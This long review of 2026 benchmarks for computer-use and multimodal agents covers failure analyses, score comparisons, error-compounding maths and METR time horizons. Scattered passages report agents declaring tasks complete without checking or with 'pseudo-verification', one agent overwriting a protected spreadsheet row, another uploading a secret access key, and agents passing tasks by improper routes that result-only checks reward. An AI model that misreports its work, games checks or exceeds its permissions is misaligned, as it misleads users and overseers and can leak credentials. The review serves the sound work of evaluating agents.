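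The agent starts with the guide and at step 9 reaches the account codes, such as 10120 for conference airfare. It can't guess these codes and won't need them until it fills in the form hundreds of steps later. It then opens the mailbox and finds the registration receipt, two airline itineraries and two Airbnb bookings. The receipt for a stay in Menlo Park lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38 before the total of $2,353.99. As with the invoice, the agent has to pick the right number from several plausible ones.

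At step 139 it opens the earlier claim and finds the employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else. At step 249 it filters the bank records for travel and gets four charges, two for flights and two for accommodation, to compare with the receipts. It then writes a short program that puts screenshots of the evidence into three Word documents, which the claim needs as attachments.

The agent starts the new claim at step 290. It enters the personal details, chooses Hong Kong dollars as the currency and selects the template for overseas travel. Over the next 200 steps it fills in five expense lines, attaches the documents and chooses an approver. It submits the claim at step 492.

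The run scored 0.76. The agent had entered the wrong location for the daily allowance, and some evidence images were missing from the attachments. These faults make the run a failure under binary completion, and a finance office might well send the claim back for the same reasons.

The agent could read a receipt, search a mailbox, write a program and fill in a form. Yuan and colleagues think that agents lose details like these because they keep what they have learned only in their condensed reasoning, where exact values can disappear before they are needed. That is plausible when the guide and the form are nearly 300 steps apart, but the final claim would look the same if the agent had misread the allowance rule at the beginning. The agent also finished with only a few steps left in its budget, so it could have corrected little even if it had noticed the mistakes.

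### A moving window, a changed rule and a metal bracket

Some agents fail because the screen changes before they act. In one task, the agent needs a suite at a Paris hotel, on a booking site where a promotional window drifts around the page. The agent takes a screenshot, locates the close button and clicks, but by then the window has moved. Yuan and colleagues call this a structural limitation of agents that work from separate screenshots, and say that more reasoning can't overcome it.

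Their own runs suggest that it can be overcome. Opus 4.7 got past the window and reached the checkout. GPT-5.5 had repeated trouble with the page, then got full marks by reading the website's code, finding the internal request that opens the checkout and sending it directly. A harness that monitored the screen continuously, or let the agent click a button by name, would probably remove the problem without changing the model.

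In another task, an accountant wants a purchase-order form filled in according to a manager's rules, posted in a team chat. While the agent is reading the requests, the manager makes an exception for a camera. A later message raises the limit on hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that read the rules only once would produce the wrong form, even if it applied them perfectly. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook in order but missed a late approval for some software. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

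The third task stays within one program for most of its 202 steps. The agent has to recreate a metal support bracket in FreeCAD, a program for designing mechanical parts, from an engineering drawing and a reference picture. It reads the dimensions, writes a script to build the shape, compares the result with the picture and revises the script twice. It then exports the part and confirms that the file exists. The holes and overall size are mostly right, but the main cylinder's diameter and the U-shaped slots are wrong, and the run scores 0.35. Comparing a model with a picture by eye won't reliably catch a cylinder that is slightly too wide.

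### Which difficulties stop the agents

Yuan and colleagues tagged every task with one or more of ten difficulties, such as changing requirements or the need for visual precision. A low score on tasks with a given tag doesn't show that the difficulty caused the failures, since an agent may go wrong before reaching it. So they examined the runs of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and gave each pairing of a run and a difficulty one of three labels:

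- **Handled** means that the agent met the difficulty and dealt with it. In a visa application, Opus 4.7 noticed that a bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme required $18,000, and asked the user for a new one.
- **Blocked** means that the agent met the difficulty and failed because of it. MiniMax M3 found some of the late changes to the purchasing rules but never combined them into a correct form.
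- **Untested** means that the run gives no evidence either way. GPT-5.5 reached a passing score in a browser game by adding a program to the page that read the picture and pressed the keys. The run says nothing about whether the model could have reacted in time by itself.

They conclude from this analysis that all the agents are weak at recovering and maintaining hidden state, which is information the instruction doesn't supply and the agent has to find, remember and keep up to date. The first four rows of the table are the difficulties they put under that heading. Each cell gives the partial score, followed by binary completion.

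| Difficulty | Tasks | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring unstated information | 43 | 50.4% / 18.6% | 47.3% / 14.0% |
| Keeping track of many items | 43 | 52.5% / 11.6% | 50.6% / 14.0% |
| Resolving conflicting sources | 39 | 48.0% / 15.4% | 51.4% / 20.5% |
| Requirements that change during the task | 10 | 45.1% / 30.0% | 46.2% / 30.0% |
| Visual and spatial precision | 45 | 43.9% / 13.3% | 51.2% / 11.1% |
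| Editing images, video, audio or 3D models | 30 | 44.0% / 13.3% | 47.0% / 6.7% |
| Following a tutorial | 22 | 43.2% / 9.1% | 37.5% / 9.1% |
| All tasks | 108 | 49.1% / 13.9% | 49.5% / 13.0% |

These scores don't show that hidden state is a particular weakness. The first three rows are close to the averages for the whole test, and both models completed three of the ten tasks with changing requirements, more than double their usual rate. Opus 4.7 had lower partial scores on visual work, media editing and tutorials, and GPT-5.5 had by far its lowest on tutorials. Yuan and colleagues warn that raw scores combine failures with different causes, so the table doesn't refute their conclusion. The evidence for it comes from the labels and from runs like the purchase order, which show that agents lose track of hidden information, but not that this is a greater weakness than reading a drawing or copying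 a technique from a video.

They also say that the failures are not about basic control of the screen. But another set of labels, which GPT-5.5 assigned from reports on the runs and people verified, shows a problem with finding or reading something on the screen in 46% of Opus 4.7's runs and 53% of Sonnet 4.6's. Such a problem can be a missed click that the agent soon corrected, so it didn't necessarily decide the result. Still, these problems were too common to dismiss, and they clearly mattered in one video-editing task. The agent had to black out every spider in a video game clip, and at one point it covered the right side of the frame when the spider was on the left.

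### Stopping too soon

Yuan and colleagues divided the agents' runs into blocks of five steps and classified what the agent was doing in each. Finding things on the screen took the largest share, at 15.5%, while working out how tools behave took 13.8% and carrying out actions took 10.1%. Recovering from mistakes and repairing them took less than 7% for every model.

The low figure for repair can't be explained by a lack of mistakes, because more than 80% of the runs by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ended with something wrong or missing in the final result. GPT-5.5 was labeled as stopping too soon or wrongly declaring success in 90 of 108 runs, and Opus 4.7 in 86. GPT-5.5 ran short of steps or time in only one run. In most cases, then, the agent could have continued but apparently didn't recognize that it needed to.

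The 7% doesn't include ordinary checking, which took another 9.8% of the effort. Yuan and colleagues expect large gains from more monitoring and self-repair, but they didn't test this. The FreeCAD run suggests that extra checking helps only if it can reveal the error, since that agent revised its work twice and still exported the wrong shape.

### Two ways of working

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 earned nearly equal partial scores but worked very differently. GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code, files or internal interfaces in 77 of its 108 runs, compared with 15 for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 combined code with the visible screen in 51 runs and relied mainly on the screen in 29. GPT-5.5's lower use of the screen probably explains much of why it used so few tokens, and it also helps explain why only 20% of its runs had a problem with reading the screen.

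GPT-5.5's approach can produce something that looks right but isn't what the user asked for. In one task, the agent had to learn an animation effect from a video and recreate it in a slide deck. GPT-5.5 identified the effect correctly, but made a series of finished pictures instead of the editable objects the task required. Opus 4.7 searched and edited within the presentation program itself, but produced only an approximation, also made from pictures. According to Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 typically substitutes something simpler for the real file, while Opus 4.7 keeps working without getting every detail right.

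Opus 4.7 was better on tasks where the agent should stop and ask the user, with a partial score of 52.0% against 43.1%, but there are only six of those tasks, so the difference means little. GPT-5.5's lead in visual precision, 51.2% to 43.9%, is better supported because it covers 45 tasks, though part of it may come from GPT-5.5 often writing code, which can place an object exactly without a mouse.

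Some of the lost points may be due to faults in the test. The labels record a possible mismatch between the agent's work and the recorded or scored result in 46 of GPT-5.5's runs and 43 of Opus 4.7's. This category is broad, including expired sessions and missing material, and a mismatch didn't necessarily change the outcome. In the visa application, however, Opus 4.7 got a corrected certificate and submitted the form but still lost points, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to a fault in the checker. Scores can also be too high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks for a programming project in which it uploaded a secret access key along with the code. A separate safety check caught the leak but didn't affect the score.

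### Scores since June

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly, but news reports have made the rise look larger than it is. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, August 2026) described a 73% "success rate" for Sai, an agent from Simular, compared with 62.57% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross took this to mean that Sai could handle about three-quarters of the tasks without human help.

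Both figures are partial scores. According to Steel.dev's tracker, the 73% was reported by Simular, which co-authored the benchmark, and Sai's binary completion was 28.25%. OpenAI reported Sol's figure without giving binary completion, but Snorkel AI ran the model separately and got a partial score of 62.7% and binary completion of 27.3%. So two agents that seemed to be ten points apart completed nearly the same share of the tasks. Steel.dev doesn't specify which release of the test Simular or OpenAI used.

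OSWorld 2.0 has had at least two releases. The June results come from the one dated 24 June 2026, and a second, dated 8 August, changed both the tasks and the grading. Almost all the newer scores come from the companies that make the agents or from partners of the benchmark. As of 3 September, the official leaderboard hadn't changed since 25 June, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

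| System | Partial score | Binary completion | Who reported it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic | August release, with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.7% | 44.3% | Snorkel AI | Release not given |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular | Release not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given | OpenAI | August release, offline subset of tasks |
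| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not given | Google | August release, offline subset, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5, second entry | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI | Release not given |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta | August release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI | Release not given |

Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice with the same effort setting and the same way of calling tools, yet the two binary completion rates differ by 13 points. Snorkel AI does not explain the difference. A likely reason is that the results come from two different releases of the test. If so, changes to the test account for a sizeable part of the apparent progress since June. The models have improved as well, since even Opus 5's lower score of 31.4% is well above Opus 4.8's 20.6%.

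The June percentages are therefore out of date, but the gap between partial and full success has hardly changed, from 34 points for Opus 4.8 to 33 for the better Opus 5 entry. Completing tasks may no longer have to cost as much. Steel.dev lists Sai at $15.70 per task, about a fifth of what Opus 4.8 cost in June, and Sai completed more tasks. More effort seems to help Opus 5 fully complete tasks as well as earn partial credit. Its two low-effort entries fully completed 18.8% and 22.3% of tasks, and both maximum-effort entries completed more.

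The findings about length, hidden state and repair describe the June models. An agent that completes 44% of the tasks may now complete some that take more than 163 minutes, and its failures may have a different mix of causes.

For the newest models, the closest evidence comes from other tests. Claude Fable 5.2's partial score of 89.3% is from a later version, OSWorld 2.1. On OSWorld 2.0, binary completion rose from about 21% to 44% as partial scores rose from 55% to 78%. If the new version behaves like the old one, a partial score of 89.3% probably means that Fable 5.2 completed more than half of the tasks. On Agents' Last Exam V1.1, another test of long professional tasks, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra first with a pass rate of 47.5% and Fable 5.2 second with 46.9%. That test relies less on graphical software, which Yuan and colleagues found was the main tool in only 34% of its public tasks.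 Agents could also use commands, code and direct connections to other programs, but the leading models still failed more than half of the tasks.

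## Scoring the steps and the files made along the way

Very different runs can get the same failing score when only the final result is checked. In the invoice task, an agent that never finds the search box and one that only forgets to save would both get zero on a check of the saved spreadsheet. Partial scoring helps only if the finished steps leave something to score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) that if a task produces its only file at the end, an agent that fails at the ninth stage looks the same as one that fails at the first. They add that stronger agents are better at reaching the required result by improper means, which a check of the result alone would reward.

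Several tests from 2026 therefore score the intermediate steps of a run. This takes far more work, because someone has to decide which steps matter and what each should produce. It also introduces a new kind of unfairness, since an agent that takes a good but unexpected route may lose points.

### The right tool and the wrong picture

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-MME*, wrote 418 tasks about images, with more than 2,000 intermediate checkpoints in total. They asked a leading model, such as Gemini 3 Pro, to describe an image and looked for a detail it missed or invented. They then found an operation, such as cropping or rotating, that let the same model see the detail, and wrote a question about that detail. Each task took more than ten hours of human work. Level 1 tasks need a single image operation, Level 2 tasks need a few steps and sometimes a web search, and Level 3 tasks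 require going back and forth between the image and the web.

The checkpoints fall along two axes, search and image. On the search axis, a judge model decides whether the agent's searches returned the information the annotators expected. On the image axis, one check is whether the agent started the necessary operation at the right step, and another is whether the resulting picture contains the evidence. For the second check, a judge model looks at the picture and answers a narrow question, such as what road name it shows. If the agent made several pictures, only one has to pass.

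Gemini 3 Pro had the best results, using ready-made image and search tools:

| April 2026 results | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro: correct final answers | 70.6% | 47.4% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: image operation started when needed | 77.9% | 75.9% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: resulting picture contains the evidence | 43.2% | 36.1% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: search checkpoints passed | 50.0% | 37.8% | 18.2% |
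| People: correct final answers | 99.0% | 92.6% | 82.3% |

Overall, Gemini 3 Pro answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.8% for people. (The paper's abstract gives 23.0% for Level 3, which is the model's score when it had to write its own image-processing code. The project's site, *Agentic-MME*, gives the 33.3%.)

On the hardest tasks, the agent usually recognized that it had to work on the image, but most of the time it didn't produce an image that showed the evidence. A weak judge doesn't seem to explain this, because Gemini 3 Pro's overall image score stayed between 63% and 66% when Wei and colleagues repeated the scoring with other judge models and human experts.

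A missed checkpoint doesn't always mean a failed step, though. At every level, Gemini 3 Pro's share of correct answers was higher than the share of evidence checkpoints it passed, so it must sometimes have seen the detail in the original image, guessed, or taken a route the annotators hadn't recorded. GPT-5.2 is a clearer case, because it passed 10.4% of the image checkpoints when it wrote its own code and 58.1% with the ready-made tools, but its correct answers rose only from 31.2% to 35.0%. So the checkpoints are more useful for finding where a run failed than for predicting which agent will succeed.

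Wei and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. For Gemini 3 Pro, 31.5% came from not using an image tool when the task needed one, 27.9% from getting stuck making redundant calls, and 27.0% from using an image tool wrongly, for instance by cropping an irrelevant region. Problems with searching accounted for 6.2%, and calls that didn't run properly for 6.0%. Only 1.4% came from misreading an image that contained the evidence.

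That last figure is low partly by design, because Wei and colleagues kept a task only if a leading model could solve it when given the correct intermediate pictures and web text. The figure also doesn't contradict AgentVista's finding that misread images caused about 40% of Gemini 3 Pro's failures. If an agent misreads a label because it never zoomed in, the failure would probably count as misidentification under AgentVista's categories and as a missing tool call under Agentic-MME's.

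To measure redundant calls, Wei and colleagues compare the agent's number of calls, *C*(agent), with that of a person who takes a short route, *C*(human):

Overthink = max(0, *C*(agent) − *C*(human)) / (*C*(human) + 1)

If a person needs two calls and the agent makes five, the result is 1. The published ratios don't all seem to average tasks the same way, so the raw call counts are easier to compare. People needed 2.15 calls per task. With the ready-made tools, Gemini 3 Pro made 4.66, and GPT-5-mini made 7.22 but answered only 37.7% of the questions correctly.

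The same model often fails to use a tool it needs and often keeps calling tools unnecessarily. *Act Wisely* (2026) describes the second error in many open-source multimodal agents, which call tools whenever they are available, even when they could answer directly. Training a model simply to use tools more, or to use them less, would correct one error and probably worsen the other.

### How one bad file spoils the rest

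A wrong crop matters most when later steps depend on it. One Level 3 task in Agentic-MME shows a picture with several brand names. The agent has to find the brand founded in France after the Second World War, identify the old brand to its right, work out which US state joined the Union in the year the old brand was founded, and give that state's 2025 minimum wage.

The French brand is Dior. A crop of the area to its right shows only fragments of blurred lettering and a golden fleece. A search on those clues leads to Brooks Brothers, which the agent should check against the picture. The company dates from 1818, the year Illinois became a state, and the answer is $15.00. If the agent instead cropped another sign, for a brand founded in 1850, it would arrive at California and $16.50. Every later search could be accurate, and nothing in the results would suggest that the agent had started from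 the wrong sign.

The search scores fit this pattern. On Level 3, Gemini 3 Pro passed between 18% and 26% of the search checkpoints, depending on how it used the tools, but missing searches and bad queries caused less than 8% of its failures. Many searches probably failed because the agent had taken the wrong clue from the image. In *MC-Search*, a test with 3,333 questions that need an average of 3.7 retrieval steps, leading models retrieved too much or too little and sometimes planned to search the wrong medium, such as text instead of images.

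Intermediate files cause similar trouble in office work. In one task from Liu, Dong and colleagues' *TOBench* (2026), also called MM-ToolBench, a customer complains that a courier smashed a food order and ate part of it, and the agent has to write an incident report based strictly on the customer's video. MiniMax M2.5 looked at only seven stills, taken roughly ten seconds apart. Working from these, it missed the courier deliberately throwing the food and arguing about a tip, and concluded that there was no evidence of aggressive behaviour, an error that careful writing could do little to fix.

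In another task, the user wants a frame from a video in which a courier explains why the job isn't worth it. The right frame shows a record of working hours and appears while the speaker gives the first reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro transcribed the speech, found where that part began and exported 42 frames, one per second. It then saved the frame at 40 seconds, which shows an unrelated outdoor scene, under the required file name.

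A small misreading can have the same effect. Gemini 3 Pro had to prepare a budget from a sketch of a wedding layout, and counted 28 chairs instead of 27. It entered the prices correctly and its formulas worked, but the total included the extra chair. A checker that looked only for the right files in the right format would have passed both the budget and the video frame.

### Checks that don't look at the result

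An agent could catch many of these mistakes by looking at what it has made, but few tests measure whether it can. According to the survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), benchmarks often give agents feedback after an action but rarely require them to judge whether the action worked and decide whether to stop, retry or recover.

TOBench makes checking the output part of the task. It has 100 tasks, 67 in customer service and 33 in making things such as slides, images and advertisements. One tool turns slides, spreadsheets and documents into pictures so the agent can see what a person would see. Under its standing instructions, the agent must verify the actual content, not just run the tools. Scripts and judge models then check the result, and a task counts as completed only if the agent met every requirement.

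In the May 2026 results, people completed 94.0% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each completed 32.0%. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, completed 41.0%, although its nine-point lead on 100 tasks could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 completed seven of the ten easy creation tasks but none of the 13 hard ones.

Liu and colleagues sorted the failures by hand and found three ways agents failed to check their work. Some declared success without looking. Some checked things that couldn't reveal the problem, such as whether a file existed or how large it was, which Liu and colleagues call pseudo-verification. Others inspected the parts but not the finished page.

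One run failed in the last two ways. A hotel manager wanted a welcome slide for Leo, a boy who was turning ten and loved space. The agent had to turn his photo into a picture of an astronaut on the moon, put it in the place marked in a template, add a title and a greeting, and insert the hotel's logo at the bottom. It made the picture, looked at it and correctly judged that it was good. Then it added the text, picture and logo to the slide by specifying coordinates.

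The agent extracted the slide's text, requested a list of its objects, confirmed that the file was in the folder and reported that the task was complete, all without looking at the slide. The finished slide had overlapping elements and formatting errors. The text check returned only the template's placeholder, "Welcome Title", and neither of the lines the agent had added. This was a warning sign, but the agent responded that the presentation looked good. It had also placed the top of the logo at 7.5, which is the bottom edge of a standard widescreen slide if the tool measures in inches.

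The agent's instructions, which came from the test rather than the hotel manager, explicitly required it to check the finished layout, and it had a tool for doing so. The failure therefore wasn't caused by missing instructions or tools. The agent had just inspected the astronaut picture, but it didn't inspect the slide.

Looking at the result doesn't always enable an agent to fix it. In another task, Qwen3.5-Plus had to place two signatures on the correct lines of a lease. It kept adjusting their position and size from turn 5 to turn 40. In the final image, the landlord's signature covered some of the printed labels, the tenant's was far from its line, and both were too large. Like the FreeCAD agent with its metal bracket, this agent needed to see more accurately or to turn what it saw into better coordinates.

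Liu and colleagues say that missing visual checks directly explain the low scores on hard creation tasks. Their examples show that such failures happen, but sorting failures by hand can't show how many of the agents would have fixed their work if they had looked at it, and the signature run suggests that some wouldn't have.

### Losing track of a growing task

An agent may also see something correctly and then fail to use it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Omni-Workspace* with 380 tasks, each starting from a folder of 5 to 12 files, including video, audio, images and documents. The agent has to find the relevant files, combine their contents with information from the web and produce a file to a given specification. In the harder tasks, it must also process the media, for instance with code, to get the answer.

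Content checks count for 90% of each score and format checks for 10%. Tasks can earn partial credit, but a task gets zero if a required file is missing or unreadable. In the November 2026 results, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average, 65.93 out of 100, and Qwen3.7-Plus averaged 64.78. None of the 18 models came from Anthropic or OpenAI, so other current agents might score higher.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues identified two problems that build up during a run. One, which they call multimodal context inflation, starts when an agent opens a video or an image. The harness adds the file to the conversation, and the model receives it again at every later step, even after extracting everything useful from it. After a few files, the model must process a large amount of old material to choose each action.

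The other problem is task-state drift, in which the agent loses track of what the user asked for, what it has found and what remains to be done. Most often, agents left out a requirement. They also lost or misused evidence they had already collected, and kept calling tools without making progress. Other failures occurred within single steps, where the most common errors were misperceiving the media and searching badly.

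OmniFocus, an addition to the harness, addresses both problems. After the agent opens an image, recording or video, it writes down the key observations, and the harness replaces the original with a short placeholder. The file stays in the folder so the agent can reopen it. The agent also keeps a list of the user's requirements, noting what would complete each one, what it has learned so far and what is still missing. The harness includes the latest version at every step.

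Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together:

| Harness | Gemini 3 Flash: score | Gemini 3 Flash: input tokens | Gemini 3.1 Pro: score | Gemini 3.1 Pro: input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.62 | 331,000 | 59.89 | 616,000 |
| Notes replace media | 57.10 | 291,000 | 63.23 | 300,000 |
| List of requirements | 60.05 | 427,000 | 64.20 | 580,000 |
| Both (OmniFocus) | 60.73 | 249,000 | 64.95 | 271,000 |

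Together, the two parts raised the scores by 5.11 and 5.06 points and cut input tokens by 24.6% and 56.0%. Gemini 3 Flash with OmniFocus slightly outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro without it, at an estimated cost of $0.15 per task compared with $1.39.

The list of requirements accounts for most of the improvement in Gemini 3 Flash's score. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, either the list or clearing away old media gave most of the gain on its own, which suggests that they partly solve the same problem. Clearing away old media may make the remaining requirements easier to follow, as a written list does.

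On these tasks, the benefits of replacing a picture with notes clearly outweighed any harm from wrong or incomplete notes, which may stay in the conversation long after the picture is gone. But even after a five-point gain, both models were still at least 35 points short of full marks. Better record-keeping can't fix a misheard recording, and an agent with a perfect list of requirements can still mark one as met when it isn't.

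### Better aim, about as many finished tasks

OSWorld-Pro, from September 2026, offers the most detailed comparison of recent models. It divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals that the agent must complete in order, such as opening a file before editing it. To build it, annotators went through recorded runs and noted which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. They produced 67,264 labels in total.

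Paying people to label every new run would be too expensive, so the model GPT-5.6 Sol scored the agents in the table. The click and drag columns show how often each kind of step made progress.

| Model | Tasks with all possible subgoals completed | Clicks | Drags and pointer moves | Possible subgoals completed | Steps per failed subgoal | Steps per impossible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
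| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 86.3% | 41.0% | 91.0% | 18.9 | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 86.7% | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 85.6% | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 88.0% | 44.9% | 89.2% | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 93.1% | 8.2 | 17.8 |

Opus 4.8 came first, but all five models scored within three points of each other, or about nine tasks. They differed much more in how they carried out the steps. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the success rate rose by 33 points for drags and six points for clicks, but the share of completed tasks rose by only one point. The average run, however, fell from 99 steps to 67. An agent that misses a button can usually see that nothing happened and click again, so better aim on these tasks saved steps but didn't lead to many more completed tasks.

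The step scores also show that models with similar results can fail at different points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each failed about a quarter of the tasks, but Opus 5 missed 14.4% of the possible subgoals and Sol missed 6.9%. If failed tasks have about as many subgoals as the others, Opus 5 left nearly 60% of the subgoals undone in a typical failed task, and Sol left a little over a quarter. Opus 5 therefore tended to break down earlier in a task than Sol did.

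Some subgoals were impossible, such as choosing a menu option that didn't exist. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 32.2 steps on each of these, and Opus 5 spent 9.5. Opus 5 seems better at judging when to stop, but part of the drop may come from giving up sooner on everything. It also spent fewer steps on the possible subgoals it failed, and it completed a smaller share of the possible subgoals. Opus 5 also doesn't always stop when it is making no progress. In one run that completed every subgoal, it got stuck several times, once for 59 steps of irrelevant actions.

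These results have limits. A model generated the tasks, although people removed unclear ones and corrected the subgoals. A subgoal counts as completed if the agent achieved it at any point, so an agent that fills in the right cell and later overwrites it could still get credit. The judge agreed with people on 94.1% of the subgoals, almost as often as a second person did (95.6%). But each task has about nine subgoals, and one wrong verdict can change whether the task counts as complete.

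The judge was less reliable on the finer labels. On an agreement scale with a maximum of 100, it scored 74.7 for whether a step made progress and 61.9 for whether a subgoal was possible, while a second person scored 94.1 and 91.6 on the same labels. The click and drag figures depend on the progress label, so small differences between models mean little. The improvement in drags from 41.0% to 74.3% is probably too large to come from judging errors alone.

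Even so, newer models have not all improved equally, and Sonnet 5 still made progress with less than half of its drags. Invalid tool calls are less common than they were, at least for strong models. Liu and colleagues found that stronger models make fewer formatting mistakes in their calls, and that their remaining errors are mostly in interpreting media and checking the final result. Wei and colleagues found that ready-made tools nearly eliminated the syntax errors that agents made when writing their own code. Choosing the right part of an image requires a different kind of precision from clicking, and there are no newer Agentic-MME results to show whether it has improved as much.

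The evidence that agents have become better at checking their work is weaker. The models that failed in TOBench date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones might well look at the hotel slide before declaring it finished. But the agents in OSWorld 2.0's June runs spent little of their effort on repair, and agents in December's tests of office work in a browser still reported most of their flawed files as finished.

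## How errors add up over a long task

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks, because every step gives it another chance to make one. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, and the agent never repairs an error. If one error is enough to spoil the result, the probability of finishing the task is

P = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes 36.6% of 100-step tasks, while one that gets 99.9% right finishes 90.5%. Someone watching the two agents for a few minutes would hardly notice the difference.

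The formula also gives *p* from a completion rate. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks and took an average of 318 steps, which implies that *p* is 0.139^(1/318), or 99.4%. That is about one fatal error every 160 steps. To complete half of the tasks, the agent would have to reduce that rate to about one every 460 steps.

The 99.4% is a poor measure of skill, though, because it depends on what counts as a step. With one call per step, Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of tasks, more than Opus 4.7, but took only 190 steps. The formula gives it 99.1%, which makes it look less reliable than Opus 4.7. Harmless steps inflate the figure. About 14% of the agents' actions on OSWorld 2.0 were just waiting, and an agent that waited more would get a higher figure without being any better at the tasks.

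### What repair changes

Real agents do fix some of their errors. If *r* is the share of errors that the agent catches and fixes, a step does lasting harm only when it goes wrong, with probability 1 − *p*, and the agent fails to fix it, with probability 1 − *r*. The chance of finishing becomes

P = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

For an agent that gets 99% of its steps right, repair makes an enormous difference:

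| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 60.6% | 20.3% |
| 80% | 81.9% | 52.9% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 72.7% |
| 95% | 95.1% | 85.3% |

Fixing nine out of ten errors raises the success rate as much as making a tenth as many. The 99.4% per-step success rate for Opus 4.7 is the rate after repairs, so if the agent fixed nine out of ten of its errors, it first went wrong on about 6% of its steps.

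The OSWorld-Pro results suggest that agents repair most of their simple errors. Only 86.3% of Opus 4.7's clicks made progress there, yet it completed about three-quarters of the tasks in runs that averaged 99 steps. If every step had failed as often as the clicks did, and any failure had ruined the task, it would have completed fewer than one task in a million. At that failure rate, it could complete three-quarters of the tasks only if about 98% of the failures were repaired or harmless.

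But the repair rate, *r*, is an average over very different errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, of which 95 are missed clicks that it notices and corrects, and five are misread figures that it never notices. Its repair rate is 95%, but the five misread figures cause all the task failures. More accurate clicking would save some steps but wouldn't help the agent complete more tasks, much as happened with better dragging on OSWorld-Pro. The formula also ignores the steps that repairs take, and some mistakes, such as sending an e-mail to the wrong person, can't be repaired.

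### Do errors strike at random?

Both formulas assume that errors are independent and that every task is equally hard. The OSWorld 2.0 scores allow a rough test of these assumptions. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8%. If it had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each checkpoint, it would pass all 27 about once in 11 million tasks, but it finished 20.6% of them.

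Complete failures are also far more common than they would be if checkpoints were independent. Opus 4.7 scored zero on 31% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 19%, although both had partial scores of nearly 50%. At that rate, with 27 independent checkpoints, a zero would be about as rare as a perfect score.

Failures therefore cluster by task. This may be because some tasks suit the agent better than others, or because a single mistake, such as working from the wrong file, can make it fail many checkpoints at once. Both probably contribute, but one run per task isn't enough to separate their effects.

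The test is rough because the checkpoints don't all carry the same weight, so a partial score of 54.8% doesn't mean the agent passed 54.8% of them. In an extreme case, one checkpoint could carry 57% of the score. An agent that passed it 21% of the time, and always passed the other 26, would average about 55% and finish 21% of the tasks even with no clustering. Unequal weights can't fully explain the result, because such an agent would never score zero, and the annotators checked that the weights were balanced. But unequal weights do make it impossible to calculate how strong the clustering is.

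### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of a task by the time a person needs for it, which avoids the problem of defining a step. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. They timed people with relevant expertise on tasks in areas such as software engineering and machine learning, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's successes:

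S(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here S(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a horizon of 59 minutes.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A 27-hour horizon means that the agent fails half of the tasks that would take a person 27 hours.

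The trend is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Analysis choices also matter more as models solve most of the available tasks. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

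### The half-life argument

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the horizon as its half-life:

S(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

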